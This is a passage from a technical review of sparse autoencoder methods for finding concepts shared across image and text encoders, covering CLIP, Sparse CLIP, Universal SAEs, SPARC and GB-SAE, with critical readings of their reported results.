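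The procedure may also make the two descriptions agree too easily, because the model that described the images was also given the matching questions and answers, and the model that described the texts was also given the images. The number of multimodal latents also depended on the data. Among the first 1,000 latents, Lanza and colleagues found 19 multimodal ones with LLaVA-NeXT's own dataset and 9 with a subset of COCO.

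## Training dictionaries whose latents serve both images and text

Reconstruction alone doesn't reward an SAE for using the same latents for images and text. Two groups have addressed this by training on matching pairs and adding a loss term that rewards the SAE when an image and its caption activate the same latents. Others have matched separate image and text latents after training, or retrained CLIP itself.

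### A penalty for using different latents

Kaushik and colleagues add what they call a group-sparse loss. Let $z_i$ be the activation of latent i on an image and $w_i$ its activation on the caption. The extra term is

$$\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

Suppose the image activates one latent at strength 1 and the caption activates a different one at strength 1. The sum is then 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate the same latent, the sum is √2, or about 1.41, so sharing a latent lowers the penalty. But the SAE can also lower it by shrinking all its activations, as with an L1 penalty, which makes the reconstructions worse.

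They also give images and texts separate biases, which can absorb the offset between the average image and the average text. At each training step, they switch off a random set of latents before applying TopK. The set is the same for an image and its caption, so both have to use the same remaining latents.

To test the result, Kaushik and colleagues classified images using only the latents. They encoded each image and each class name, then picked the class whose latent activations had the highest cosine similarity with the image's. If a dictionary is completely split between image and text latents, every similarity is zero and this method cannot work. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, a standard TopK SAE on CLIP reached 65.7% accuracy. The group-sparse loss raised this to 80.8%, and the random masks to 84.2%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 37.3%, compared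 with 68.6% for CLIP's own embeddings.

They also trained a linear classifier to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities and looked up the names of the latents that contributed most to it. These names included "cactus" and "heron" with the standard SAE, and "blond girl" and "blonde woman" with the new one. The latter names fit the known correlation between blond hair and gender in this dataset.

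Lee and colleagues later found that adding the group-sparse loss to an SAE for CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder raised the mean squared reconstruction error on COCO from 0.090 to 0.105.

### The Iso-Energy assumption

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from an assumption about how a shared concept should behave. If a concept is truly shared, its latent should have the same energy in images and in texts. Energy here means the average squared activation, so for latent k

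$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}(z_k^2)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}(z_k^2)$$

They call this the Iso-Energy assumption. Concepts specific to one modality, such as bad cropping in a photograph, don't have to satisfy it.

Some assumption is necessary because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well. Iso-Energy is supposed to help choose among them.

Their aligned SAE uses matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time. For a batch of b matching pairs, the loss is

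$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{n=1}^{b}\cos\big(z_n^{\text{image}},\,z_n^{\text{text}}\big)$$

where $z_n^{\text{image}}$ and $z_n^{\text{text}}$ contain the activations of all latents on an image and on its caption.

This loss requires more than equal energy. Suppose a latent has activations of 2 and 0 on two images, and 0 and 2 on their captions. Its energy is 2 in both modalities, so it satisfies Iso-Energy. But it never fires on both an image and its caption, so it adds nothing to the cosine similarities that the loss rewards. Dhimoïla and colleagues present Iso-Energy as a constraint that doesn't require matching individual examples, but their training loss does require it.

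The weight β is near 0.0001. On CLIP, smaller values had almost no effect. Above 0.001, some latents became active on every input, which raises the similarity of all pairs without representing anything. The group uses the largest β that keeps the explained variance within 0.05 of the plain SAE's.

### A test with known directions

The alignment term might create bimodal latents even if the embeddings contain no shared directions. To check this, Dhimoïla and colleagues generated artificial embeddings from known dictionaries, with similarity statistics close to CLIP's. In one version, each shared concept had nearly the same direction in both modalities (a cosine similarity of 0.999). In the other, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.1 higher than between an average image and its caption.

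They then paired each learned latent with a true one and calculated how similar their activation patterns were on average. They call this the mean matching accuracy:

| Artificial data | Plain SAE | Aligned SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared directions | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Different directions | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The alignment term helped considerably when the directions were shared but made hardly any difference otherwise. All four SAEs had an R² of at least 0.99, so reconstruction quality did not reveal that the plain SAE had failed on the shared directions.

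This is good evidence that a small β doesn't simply force concepts together. But 0.52 is far from a full recovery, even though the method was designed for this case. The test also covers only two clear-cut situations. In CLIP, some concepts may have almost the same direction in images and texts while others differ a lot, and the test doesn't measure how well a single β would handle such a mixture.

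### Results on six encoders

The group then trained plain and aligned SAEs on a million image-caption pairs from LAION, a collection of images from the internet. Each SAE had 8 times as many latents as the embedding had dimensions, with about 20 active per input.

Bridge scores measure how strongly pairs of latents connect images with captions. A pair scores high if its two latents fire on matching images and captions and have similar directions. The contribution of bimodal latents is measured by the total score of all pairs that include at least one bimodal latent, divided by the total for pairs of unimodal latents. If this ratio is above 1, bimodal latents account for most of the connection.

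| Encoder | R², plain | R², aligned | Bridge ratio, plain | Bridge ratio, aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.859 | 0.837 | 0.33 | 4.23 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.793 | 0.787 | 1.57 | 4.09 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.754 | 0.742 | 4.07 | 16.02 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.755 | 0.747 | 8.74 | 16.58 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 | 0.784 | 1.37 | 2.18 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.71 | 1.48 |

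(OpenCLIP is an open-source implementation of CLIP.)

Reconstruction got slightly worse on five of the six encoders, and the ratio rose on all six. It rose more than tenfold for CLIP ViT-B/32 and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 for the others, although Dhimoïla and colleagues say it rose by more than an order of magnitude across models.

Their definition of "bimodal" is also broad. A latent qualifies if images supply between 5% and 95% of its energy, so it can fire almost entirely on images. They report that the exact cutoff matters little, because this share is near 0, 0.5 or 1 for most latents.

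The baseline is a bigger problem. On CLIP ViT-B/32, the plain matching pursuit SAE had a ratio of 0.33, while an ordinary TopK SAE had a ratio of 1.98 without any alignment term, though it reconstructed less well, with an R² of 0.78. So part of the improvement just makes up for a weakness of matching pursuit. That weakness is surprising, since matching pursuit had earlier produced more evenly spread modality scores than standard SAEs.

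### Removing the unimodal latents

If bimodal latents carry the connection between images and captions, it should be possible to delete the unimodal ones and still match the two. Dhimoïla and colleagues set the unimodal latents of the aligned SAE to zero and decoded the rest. They then measured how often the correct match came out on top among 256 candidates:

| Encoder | Original embeddings | SAE reconstructions | Unimodal latents removed | Averages subtracted |
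| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 97% | 88.2% | 76.0% | 89.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 97% | 90.9% | 89.1% | 91.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 98% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| SigLIP | 96% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 36% | 30.7% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Removing the unimodal latents reduced the distance between the average image and the average text from 0.52–1.08 to 0.03–0.07, which by this measure almost eliminates the modality gap. The effect on retrieval was small for most encoders, but CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 12 percentage points. On COCO, which the SAEs had not seen in training, the average loss was 5 points. The abstract's claim that removal works "without harming performance" is therefore too strong.

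The table also shows that the SAE's imperfect reconstructions often reduce retrieval performance more than removing the unimodal latents does. The difference is even clearer for classification with CLIP ViT-B/32, where replacing the original embeddings with reconstructions lowered ImageNet accuracy from 60% to 35%, and then removing the unimodal latents lowered it only to 34%.

The right-hand column shows results for a simple alternative, subtracting the average image from all reconstructed images and the average text from all reconstructed texts. This gave better retrieval on every encoder than removing latents did, so finding the unimodal latents is unnecessary if the goal is only to match images with captions.

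However, subtracting averages doesn't make the two distributions alike. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the difference between them with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far one set of points has to move to match the other. Subtracting the averages lowered this distance by 0.09 on average, while removing unimodal latents lowered it by 0.26. Removal also carried over better to COCO. Subtracting averages calculated on LAION left COCO's mean image and text embeddings at least 0.35 apart, while removing the latents left them at most 0.22 apart.

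The strongest unimodal latents were near-copies of each other. In one group of text-only latents, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and no two latents fired together. Half of all inputs were texts, and the group was active on 46% of inputs, so about nine in ten texts activated exactly one of these latents. Together, these latents acted as a bias term for texts, as we would expect if the SAE has to reproduce the offset between images and texts. Weaker unimodal latents were more specific, with some firing on badly cropped images and others on texts full of names.

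Removal also changes searches that combine a picture with text. For example, one might search for a sapphire by adding the embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby picture. Adding the whole text embedding moves the query outside the region where image embeddings lie. For CLIP ViT-L/14, a simple classifier could tell such queries from real images with 95% accuracy. This fell to 76% when the group added only the text's bimodal part. The searches hardly improved, with average recall on a fashion dataset rising from 74.3% to 75.0%.

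### Did the loss discover the bimodal latents?

The plain and aligned SAEs reconstruct CLIP ViT-B/32's embeddings almost equally well, but they connect images and captions through different latents. Most of the connection comes from pairs of unimodal latents in the plain SAE, which is close to what Papadimitriou and colleagues had described, and from bimodal latents in the aligned SAE. The alignment term may have revealed a structure that the plain SAE missed, or it may have created it.

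Dhimoïla and colleagues reply mainly with the synthetic test, in which the term didn't create false bimodal latents. They also report a score that the loss doesn't directly target, which measures whether the directions of unimodal latents separate images from texts well and those of bimodal latents separate them badly. The score improved on all six encoders, for example from 0.85 to 0.92 on CLIP ViT-B/32. They argue that researchers should choose assumptions that fit the structure they want to study, and they describe Iso-Energy as a way of selecting one solution from many.

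The bridge ratio is weak evidence of discovery because it rises when latents fire on both an image and its caption, which the loss rewards. The removal experiment is more convincing because the loss doesn't guarantee that the decoded bimodal part alone can pick the right caption from 256. For the larger encoders, that part nearly always matches the full reconstruction's performance on this task.

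This result doesn't establish that CLIP has one direction per concept. If the image and text directions for "dog" differ, an aligned SAE can use a bimodal latent for the part they share and unimodal latents for the differences. Removing the unimodal latents leaves the shared part in both modalities, so retrieval works. A plain SAE can instead use one latent for the whole image direction and another for the whole text direction. Both dictionaries describe the same vectors, so we can't use retrieval to determine which is correct.

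On CLIP ViT-B/32, aligned SAEs trained with different seeds agreed with each other less than plain ones did, with the average distance between dictionaries rising from 0.15 to 0.22. If the Iso-Energy assumption singled out the correct dictionary, they should have agreed more. Dhimoïla and colleagues point out that a stable dictionary isn't necessarily a true one, but the result still counts against the idea that the assumption is enough to identify the correct dictionary. CLIP's embeddings can be described mostly with shared latents, and training with the alignment loss produces that description.

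### Why alignment can cost reconstruction

Lee and colleagues argue that alignment losses reduce the modality split only by making reconstruction worse. They prove this for a single concept whose image and text directions have cosine similarity ρ and an SAE that activates one latent per input.

Their version of the Iso-Energy loss multiplies each latent's activation on the image by its activation on the caption, adds up the products and subtracts the sum with weight λ. If the concept has strength 1, two separate latents give a total loss of 0. The best shared latent gives

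$$(1-\rho)-\lambda\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

The left-hand part is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand is the reward for alignment. Sharing is the better solution when λ exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.489, which corresponds to the average distance Lee and colleagues measured between image and text directions, the threshold is 0.69.

The group-sparse loss has three possible solutions. At the same ρ, separate latents have a loss of 2λ, a shared latent has a loss of 0.51 + 1.22λ, and switching both off has a loss of 2. Sharing therefore gives the lowest loss only if λ is between about 0.66 and 1.22. If λ is larger, the loss is lowest when the SAE doesn't represent the concept.

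Experiments on artificial embeddings showed the same pattern. Raising the weight of the Iso-Energy loss improved alignment but made the SAE worse at recovering the true directions. Raising the weight of the group-sparse loss eventually worsened both alignment and recovery.

The proofs rely on only one latent being active. With two, the SAE could add a correction to a shared latent, and alignment would reduce sparsity instead of accuracy. The thresholds also can't be compared directly with the β of 0.0001 that Dhimoïla and colleagues used, because their loss first scales each set of activations to length 1.

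### Matching separate dictionaries after training

Lee and colleagues propose leaving the directions unchanged. They again train separate SAEs on images and texts and correlate their activations over matching image-text pairs. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total correlation. Finally, they renumber the text latents so that each has the same index as its image partner.

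They compared this with three SAEs trained on both modalities, all on CLIP ViT-B/32. The separate SAEs had 4,096 latents each and the shared ones had 8,192, so the total size was the same. Retrieval used only the latents, and the retrieval figures are the percentage of COCO searches in which the correct result ranked first. "Categories matched" is how many of 65 COCO object categories have the same index for their best image latent and best text latent.

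| Method | Error on COCO | Image to text | Text to image | ImageNet accuracy | Categories matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% | 16 |
| Shared SAE with Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% | 18 |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% | 5 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% | 29 |

Matching more than doubled retrieval performance with no loss in reconstruction. It can't affect reconstruction, since it only changes the numbering.

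The comparison is a little unfair to the Iso-Energy loss, because Lee and colleagues added it to a TopK SAE, while Dhimoïla and colleagues had used it with matching pursuit. The advantage of matching also depends on the setting. With 64 active latents instead of 32, the group-sparse SAE did slightly better than matching at finding captions for images (11.8% against 11.2%) and much better on ImageNet (33.0% against 19.3%). On the larger OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, matching did slightly better than the ordinary shared SAE at finding captions (27.4% against 26.5%) but much worse on ImageNet (42.4% against 50.9%).

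In the table, the group-sparse SAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy but matched only 5 categories. Classification uses all active latents together, so it can work even if no single latent is best for a category in both images and text.

One-to-one pairing matches a text latent for bananas with only one image latent, even if several correspond to it, and matches an image latent for bad cropping with a text latent even if none fits. More flexible methods did better at retrieval in a single run. Procrustes alignment, which can mix latents, found the right caption for 25.5% of images, compared with 18.7% for one-to-one pairing. But after the mixing, a coordinate no longer stands for one latent, so the result is harder to interpret.

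Matching also does not achieve the original goal of a single latent for both modalities. The image latent for dogs and the text latent for dogs keep their own directions and share only an index. If CLIP does use different directions for the same concept in images and text, separate latents may describe it more accurately than a single shared one.

Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, also align the two modalities without retraining CLIP. They use canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a classical statistical method. It looks for a direction a for images and a direction b for texts whose projections are as strongly correlated as possible over matching pairs (x, y):

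$$\max_{a,b}\ \text{corr}(a\cdot x,\ b\cdot y)$$

CCA then finds further pairs of directions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Correlation ignores constant offsets, so the gap between the average image and text embeddings doesn't affect the result. The image and text directions in a pair can also differ. Gordon and colleagues show that CCA's objective is closely related to the kind of contrastive loss used to train CLIP. They add a sparsity constraint to get more distinct concepts, and report that this improves results on tasks such as removing or editing a concept.

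### Sparsity during CLIP's own training

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) train a new CLIP model whose embeddings are already sparse, instead of using an SAE. They add a ReLU after the final projection, which sets negative coordinates to zero, and widen the projection to 55,296 outputs, 72 times the usual 768. The model still learns by matching images with captions, with no decoder or reconstruction loss.

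A ReLU can make embeddings sparse because the contrastive loss trains the model to give mismatched images and captions low similarities. When no coordinate is negative, the dot product of two embeddings is zero only if they share no active coordinates, so the model has to activate mostly different coordinates for a mismatched image and caption.

By the same reasoning, a contrastive loss on non-negative embeddings rules out a complete modality split, which a reconstruction loss allows. If images used one half of the coordinates and texts the other half, every image-text similarity would be zero, and the model could not distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones.

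In small experiments, the ReLU lowered accuracy unless the embedding also became much wider. Using an L1 penalty or TopK to enforce sparsity worked less well than using the ReLU. Qin and colleagues think this is because those methods make the embeddings very sparse from the start of training, while sparsity develops gradually with a ReLU.

Qin and colleagues then trained a ViT-L/14 model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. On average, 0.66% of its coordinates were active, or about 365. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 77.1%, compared with 78.0% for a dense model. Its average over six image classification benchmarks was slightly higher than the dense model's, at 75.6% against 75.1%. It was somewhat worse at retrieval on COCO, where it found the right caption for 59.9% of images and the dense model did so for 62.7%. An even sparser version reached 57.0%. They suspect that sparse models concentrate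 on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several things.

Trained SAEs lose much more than this. Lee and colleagues' matched SAEs retrieved the right caption for 22.6% of COCO images with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. Qin and colleagues measured 56.4% for the same encoder's dense embeddings, though the two groups may have used different test sets.

Most coordinates of the sparse model fire on both images and texts, and most already did after 1% of training. The researchers could therefore name a coordinate by checking which of about 98,600 words activated it most. One "British" coordinate responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, and the words that activate it are mostly city names. Some coordinates changed meaning during training. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham.

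The coordinates also scored higher than the latents of two existing CLIP SAEs on Clarity, which measures the similarity among images that activate the same unit. The sparser model scored 0.56, the SAEs 0.52, and the ImageNet dataset as a whole 0.49. The difference is modest, and the SAEs were trained on different encoders. The sparse model's coordinates also fire less often, which can by itself raise the score.

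These coordinates are usually called neurons of the new model, not latents. The ReLU gives them a privileged basis, which ordinary CLIP embeddings lack.

SAEs for ordinary CLIP describe embeddings that already exist, so we can check how much of those embeddings they miss. Sparse CLIP's shared coordinates are themselves the embedding. There is no earlier representation to compare them with, so we can only test whether the new model is as useful as a dense one. For classification it roughly is, but the wider projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues don't know how much of the performance is due to that. They also say that insights from their models don't transfer directly to existing dense ones. A CLIP model can evidently learn units that serve both images and text, but this doesn't show that the original CLIP has a single direction for surfboards.

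## One dictionary for several encoders

CLIP's two encoders place their outputs in one joint space, but DINOv2, an ImageNet classifier and the language model BERT share no such space. Their activation vectors can differ in number of dimensions, and even when the dimensions match, the models may represent "dog" along unrelated directions. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post, shows this for language models that differ only in their random seed. SAEs trained on these models learned matching features, but an SAE from one model reconstructed the other's activations less accurately than simply predicting their mean, unless the author first rotated the activations with a suitable matrix.

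So models can share concepts without sharing directions. "Sharing" a concept can mean that two models learned it independently, that a joint training objective made them use the same latent index for it, or that the latent with that index represents the same thing in both models. Testing whether models learned the same concepts independently requires training their SAEs separately, so that nothing pushes the dictionaries to agree.

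### Comparing separately trained dictionaries

Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, did this for 21 encoders, including the image and text encoders of CLIP-type models, vision-only encoders such as DINOv2, and the language models BERT and DeBERTa. Every SAE used TopK with k = 32 and an expansion factor of 8. The main experiments used COCO images and their captions as inputs, so an image latent and a text latent can be correlated over matching pairs.

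For each latent i of model A, let $\rho_i$ be its highest correlation with any latent of model B, and $S_i$ its total activation over the dataset. The similarity of A to B is the weighted average

$$\text{wMPPC}_{A\to B}=\frac{\sum_i S_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

Weighted Max Pairwise Pearson Correlation (wMPPC) takes each latent in A, finds its highest correlation with any latent in B, and averages these correlations weighted by each A latent's total activation. If A has two latents with total activations of 300 and 100, and their best correlations with latents in B are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is (180 + 20)/400 = 0.5. The score from B to A can differ, because B may have many latents that nothing in A matches.

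Two reference values help to interpret the scores. Two SAEs trained on the same CLIP image encoder scored 0.585, so a realistic maximum is well below 1. After Cornet and colleagues shuffled the images, the score was 0.0125. These are the averages for the large encoders on COCO:

| Comparison | All layers | Last layer only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image encoder to image encoder | 0.463 | 0.265 |
| Text encoder to text encoder | 0.367 | 0.249 |
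| Image encoder to text encoder | 0.204 | 0.213 |
| Text encoder to image encoder | 0.168 | 0.173 |

In the last layer, image latents match text encoders almost as well as they match other image encoders. This doesn't require training on image-text pairs. DINOv2, which wasn't trained on such pairs, scored 0.254 towards CLIP's text encoder and 0.216 towards BERT. CLIP's own image encoder scored slightly lower than DINOv2 towards CLIP's text encoder, at 0.220.

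This is good evidence that some concepts emerge independently in different models. But the scores also depend on the data. With image-text pairs from LAION, the average last-layer score from image to text encoders was only 0.119, which Cornet and colleagues attribute to worse captions. Correlated latents also don't always have the same meaning.

### Visual features that CLIP shares with language models

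Cornet and colleagues then looked for latents of CLIP's image encoder that language models match better than vision-only encoders do. They ranked the latents by

$$\Delta_i=S_i\Big(\big(\min_{G}\rho_i\big)^2-\big(\max_{H}\rho_i\big)^2\Big)$$

where G contains BERT and DeBERTa, and H contains DINOv2, an ImageNet-trained ViT and MambaVision, another vision-only encoder. A latent ranks high only if both language models have a good match for it and none of the three vision models does. For example, if the correlations are at least 0.5 in G and at most 0.3 in H, the bracket is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

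The researchers inspected the top 1% (81 of 8,192 latents) and found five recurring kinds of feature:

- children in specific situations, such as birthday parties or brushing their teeth
- rooms of the house
- types of vehicle, such as a latent for trains that covers both steam trains and high-speed trains
- pets behaving unusually, such as cats wearing ties or sitting on laptops
- photographs that look old

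They also ran the search with G made up of the image encoders of other CLIP-type models instead of the language models. The list was similar but included regional features, such as African animals or Italian food, and a latent for things people ride, from horses to jet skis. Sixteen latents were in the top 1% of both searches.

Two random selections of 81 latents would share about one. But both searches used the same weights $S_i$ and excluded latents with good matches in the same vision models, so we should expect some extra overlap. Cornet and colleagues conclude that text training gave CLIP these features. Their result comes from a systematic search and fits the differences between CLIP and DINOv2 described earlier. However, people chose the categories by looking at the top images, and the vision-only models also differ from CLIP in their training images.

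### Universal SAEs

Matching dictionaries after training leaves each model with its own numbering of latents. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) instead trains all the dictionaries together so that the models share one list of 6,144 latents. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the models' vectors can differ in size.

Each training step works as follows:

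1. Pick one model at random and encode a batch of its activations with its own TopK encoder.
2. Pass the resulting code to every model's decoder, to reconstruct what each model computed for the same image patches.
3. Add up the reconstruction errors, and update only the encoder and decoder of the model picked in step 1.

Suppose the ViT encoder uses latent 7 for dogs, while DINOv2's decoder produces its dog direction from latent 12. A code from ViT then gives a poor reconstruction of DINOv2's activations. Training can lower this error by changing the ViT encoder to use latent 12 for dogs. This doesn't require specifying in advance which latents correspond, but it does require matching patches across models. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore resampled DINOv2's grid of patches to match the other models' grids.

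They used the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet. When the code came from the same model, R² was 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for ViT. Separate SAEs reached about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two, so sharing a dictionary lowered R² moderately. R² between different models was positive but lower. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured an average of 0.20 between different models with the same three encoders, which means that a code from one model explains, on average, about 20% of the variance in another.

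### How many latents are universal?

Thasarathan and colleagues measure how evenly a latent fires across M models. If $p_i$ is the share of its firings that come from model i, its firing entropy is

$$\text{FE}=-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i$$

A latent that fires equally often in all three models scores 1. One that fires equally often in two and never in the third scores log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. Scores peaked near both values. Over 1,000 of the 6,144 latents were at the peak near 1, and few scored below 0.2.

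But a latent could still score 1 if it fired on 1% of patches in each model but never on the same patches. A stricter measure is the co-fire proportion, the share of a latent's firings in one model that coincide with firings in all the others. It was above 50% for roughly the 100 latents with the most energy. The averages were much lower, at 34% for SigLIP, 33% for ViT and 27% for DINOv2.

Thasarathan and colleagues take DINOv2's lower figure to mean that SigLIP and ViT have more concepts in common. The measure can't show this, because a co-firing is counted only when a latent fires in all three models. A lower proportion in DINOv2 only means that the latent fires more often in DINOv2 than in the other two. Thasarathan and colleagues also report that latents with more co-firings tend to have more energy (a correlation of 0.63) and conclude that universal concepts are more important. Part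 of that correlation is automatic, since a latent that fires often will usually have both more energy and more co-firings.

The universal latents included ones for colours, curves, thin wiry objects, bolts, dog faces and open animal mouths. Latents that fired only in DINOv2 responded to geometry, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes. Some SigLIP latents responded both to objects and to related text.

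The group matched the universal dictionary with separately trained ones to see whether joint training changes which concepts an SAE finds. Only 23% of SigLIP's directions had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT. The group suggests that universal training discovers concepts that separate training may miss. But SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds can differ just as much, as they did for SigLIP2. Without a comparison between seeds for DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, the low overlap is weak evidence of new concepts.

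### SPARC and the global choice of latents

Universal SAEs encourage a common numbering but don't enforce it. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) selects the active latents jointly for all models. Each model s has an encoder that gives every latent a score, collected in the vector $h^s$. SPARC adds up each latent's scores across the models and finds the k latents with the highest sums. Each model then keeps its own scores for those k latents, with negative ones set to zero. This method is called Global TopK, while Local TopK selects the latents separately for each model.

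For example, suppose a photograph shows a cat on a sofa, but the caption mentions only the cat. The image encoder gives the cat latent a score of 2 and the sofa latent 3, while the text encoder gives them 4 and 0.5. With k = 1, Local TopK keeps the sofa latent for the image and the cat latent for the caption. Global TopK adds the two encoders' scores, which gives 6 for the cat and 3.5 for the sofa, so it keeps the cat latent for both, with an activation of 2 for the image and 4 for the caption.

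The joint choice ensures that the latents' numbers agree. A second part of the method trains each model's code to carry information about the others:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_s E\big(x^s,D_s(z^s)\big)+\lambda\sum_{s\ne t}E\big(x^t,D_t(z^s)\big)$$

Here $x^s$ is the activation vector of model s, $z^s$ is its code, $D_s$ is its decoder and E is a normalised squared error. The right-hand sum is the cross-reconstruction loss. Unlike a Universal SAE, SPARC encodes the activations of all models at every training step.

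The main experiment used DINOv2 and CLIP's image and text encoders, with 8,192 latents and k = 64. To compare a latent's meaning across models, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test images that most activated it in each model and counted their Open Images labels. They calculated a Jaccard similarity between two models by taking the smaller and larger count for each label, then dividing the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. If the counts are 40 cats and 10 sofas in one model, and 30 cats and 20 sofas in another, the similarity is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20) = 0.67.

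| Method | Mean Jaccard similarity | Latents active in all three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global TopK with cross-reconstruction (SPARC) | 0.80 | 84% |
| Global TopK only | 0.73 | 98% |
| Local TopK with cross-reconstruction | 0.26 | 44% |
| Local TopK only | 0.17 | 86% |
| Universal SAE | 0.22 | 45% |

With Local TopK and no cross-reconstruction, nothing connects the three dictionaries, so 0.17 is roughly the score for unrelated latents. The Universal SAE scored only slightly higher, although its many dead latents may have lowered the average.

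Most of SPARC's advantage comes from selecting latents jointly, which makes the 0.80 hard to interpret. A latent can be active in a model only if the summed scores select it. With these settings, the average live latent is selected for about 1,000 of the 112,699 test images, and these are the same images for all three models. The models' top 50 lists for that latent must therefore come from the same small pool. If a latent were selected for exactly 50 images and active on all of them in each model, its similarity would be 1 whatever the encoders represented. A stricter test would train with Global TopK but select latents separately for each model at test time.

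### Vision pairs and vision-text pairs

The Jaccard scores are averages over all pairs of models, but Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also report R² for each pair. The code comes from the model on the left of the arrow, and the decoder reconstructs the one on the right:

| Pair | SPARC | Local TopK | Universal SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 → CLIP image | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| CLIP image → DINOv2 | 0.56 | −0.39 | 0.02 |
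| CLIP image → CLIP text | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| CLIP text → CLIP image | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| DINOv2 → CLIP text | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| CLIP text → DINOv2 | 0.41 | −4.49 | −0.01 |

SPARC does best on every pair, and its results for vision with text are only a little lower than those for the two vision models. But it is worse than Local TopK at reconstructing a model from its own code, with an R² of 0.73 versus 0.87 for CLIP's text encoder and 0.66 versus 0.73 for the image encoder.

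These numbers may be misleading for two reasons. Global TopK uses the target model's scores to help choose the latents, so the code attributed to the text encoder already contains some information about the image. The Universal SAE also seems to have trained badly here. Its R² for reconstructing DINOv2 from DINOv2's own code was 0.11, compared with 0.77 in the original paper. The gap could come from the different inputs or from a difference in scaling, since models with larger activations dominate a summed error.

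A larger experiment with ten encoders shows a further problem. The Universal SAE reconstructed the text encoder E5 with an R² of 0.79 from every source, including vision-only models, but a picture is unlikely to predict its caption's embedding as well as the caption itself does. Most of the 0.79 probably comes from a constant vector that the decoder has learned to output, which R² should not count as explained variance. If the other R² values have the same flaw, those for CLIP are too high. The values for DINOv2 are probably more reliable, because the same comparison gives an R² close to zero for that model.

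Global TopK had a far smaller advantage over Local TopK in a practical test than in Jaccard scores, which were 0.80 and 0.26. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the dot product between the codes for a class name and an image to locate objects with DINOv2, which was never trained on text. They measured the overlap between the highlighted area and the true object, where 1 is a perfect match. SPARC scored 0.143, close to the 0.157 of ordinary CLIP similarity. Local TopK scored 0.129 and the Universal SAE 0.100. The codes evidently carry some common meaning between text and DINOv2.

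### Does a shared latent mean the same thing in each model?

Universal SAEs and SPARC show that a joint objective can make several models share one set of latent indices. Because each model keeps its own encoder and decoder, a latent isn't guaranteed to have the same meaning in every model. For example, latent 12 can respond to somewhat different things in DINOv2 and SigLIP as long as the reconstructions are good enough on average.

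Thasarathan and colleagues looked for such differences by generating, for each model, an artificial image that activates a chosen latent as strongly as possible. A latent's images often showed recognisably similar content across models, such as crosses or keypads, but curves and other simple patterns were larger in DINOv2's. For a latent that seemed to respond to brown grass, some models' images also contained birds. These are selected examples, but they illustrate how a latent can have similar top photographs in several models and still depend on different things in each.

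Zhu and Luo argue that Universal SAEs and SPARC align only the index numbers of the latents, while the concepts remain specific to each model. Their alternative, GB-SAE, uses one encoder and one shared decoder for all models, plus a private decoder for each. A fixed random projection first maps all activations to 768 dimensions. A learned gate assigns each latent mostly to the shared decoder or mostly to the private ones. An extra loss term favors activating the same shared latents across models when the input is the same.

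On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the full GB-SAE had an average R² of 0.60, and the shared decoder alone reached 0.54. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.54 with cross-model averages of 0.41 for SPARC and 0.20 for Universal SAEs. This comparison gives GB-SAE an advantage, because its shared decoder reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own code, while the SPARC and Universal SAE figures are for reconstruction from a different model's code.

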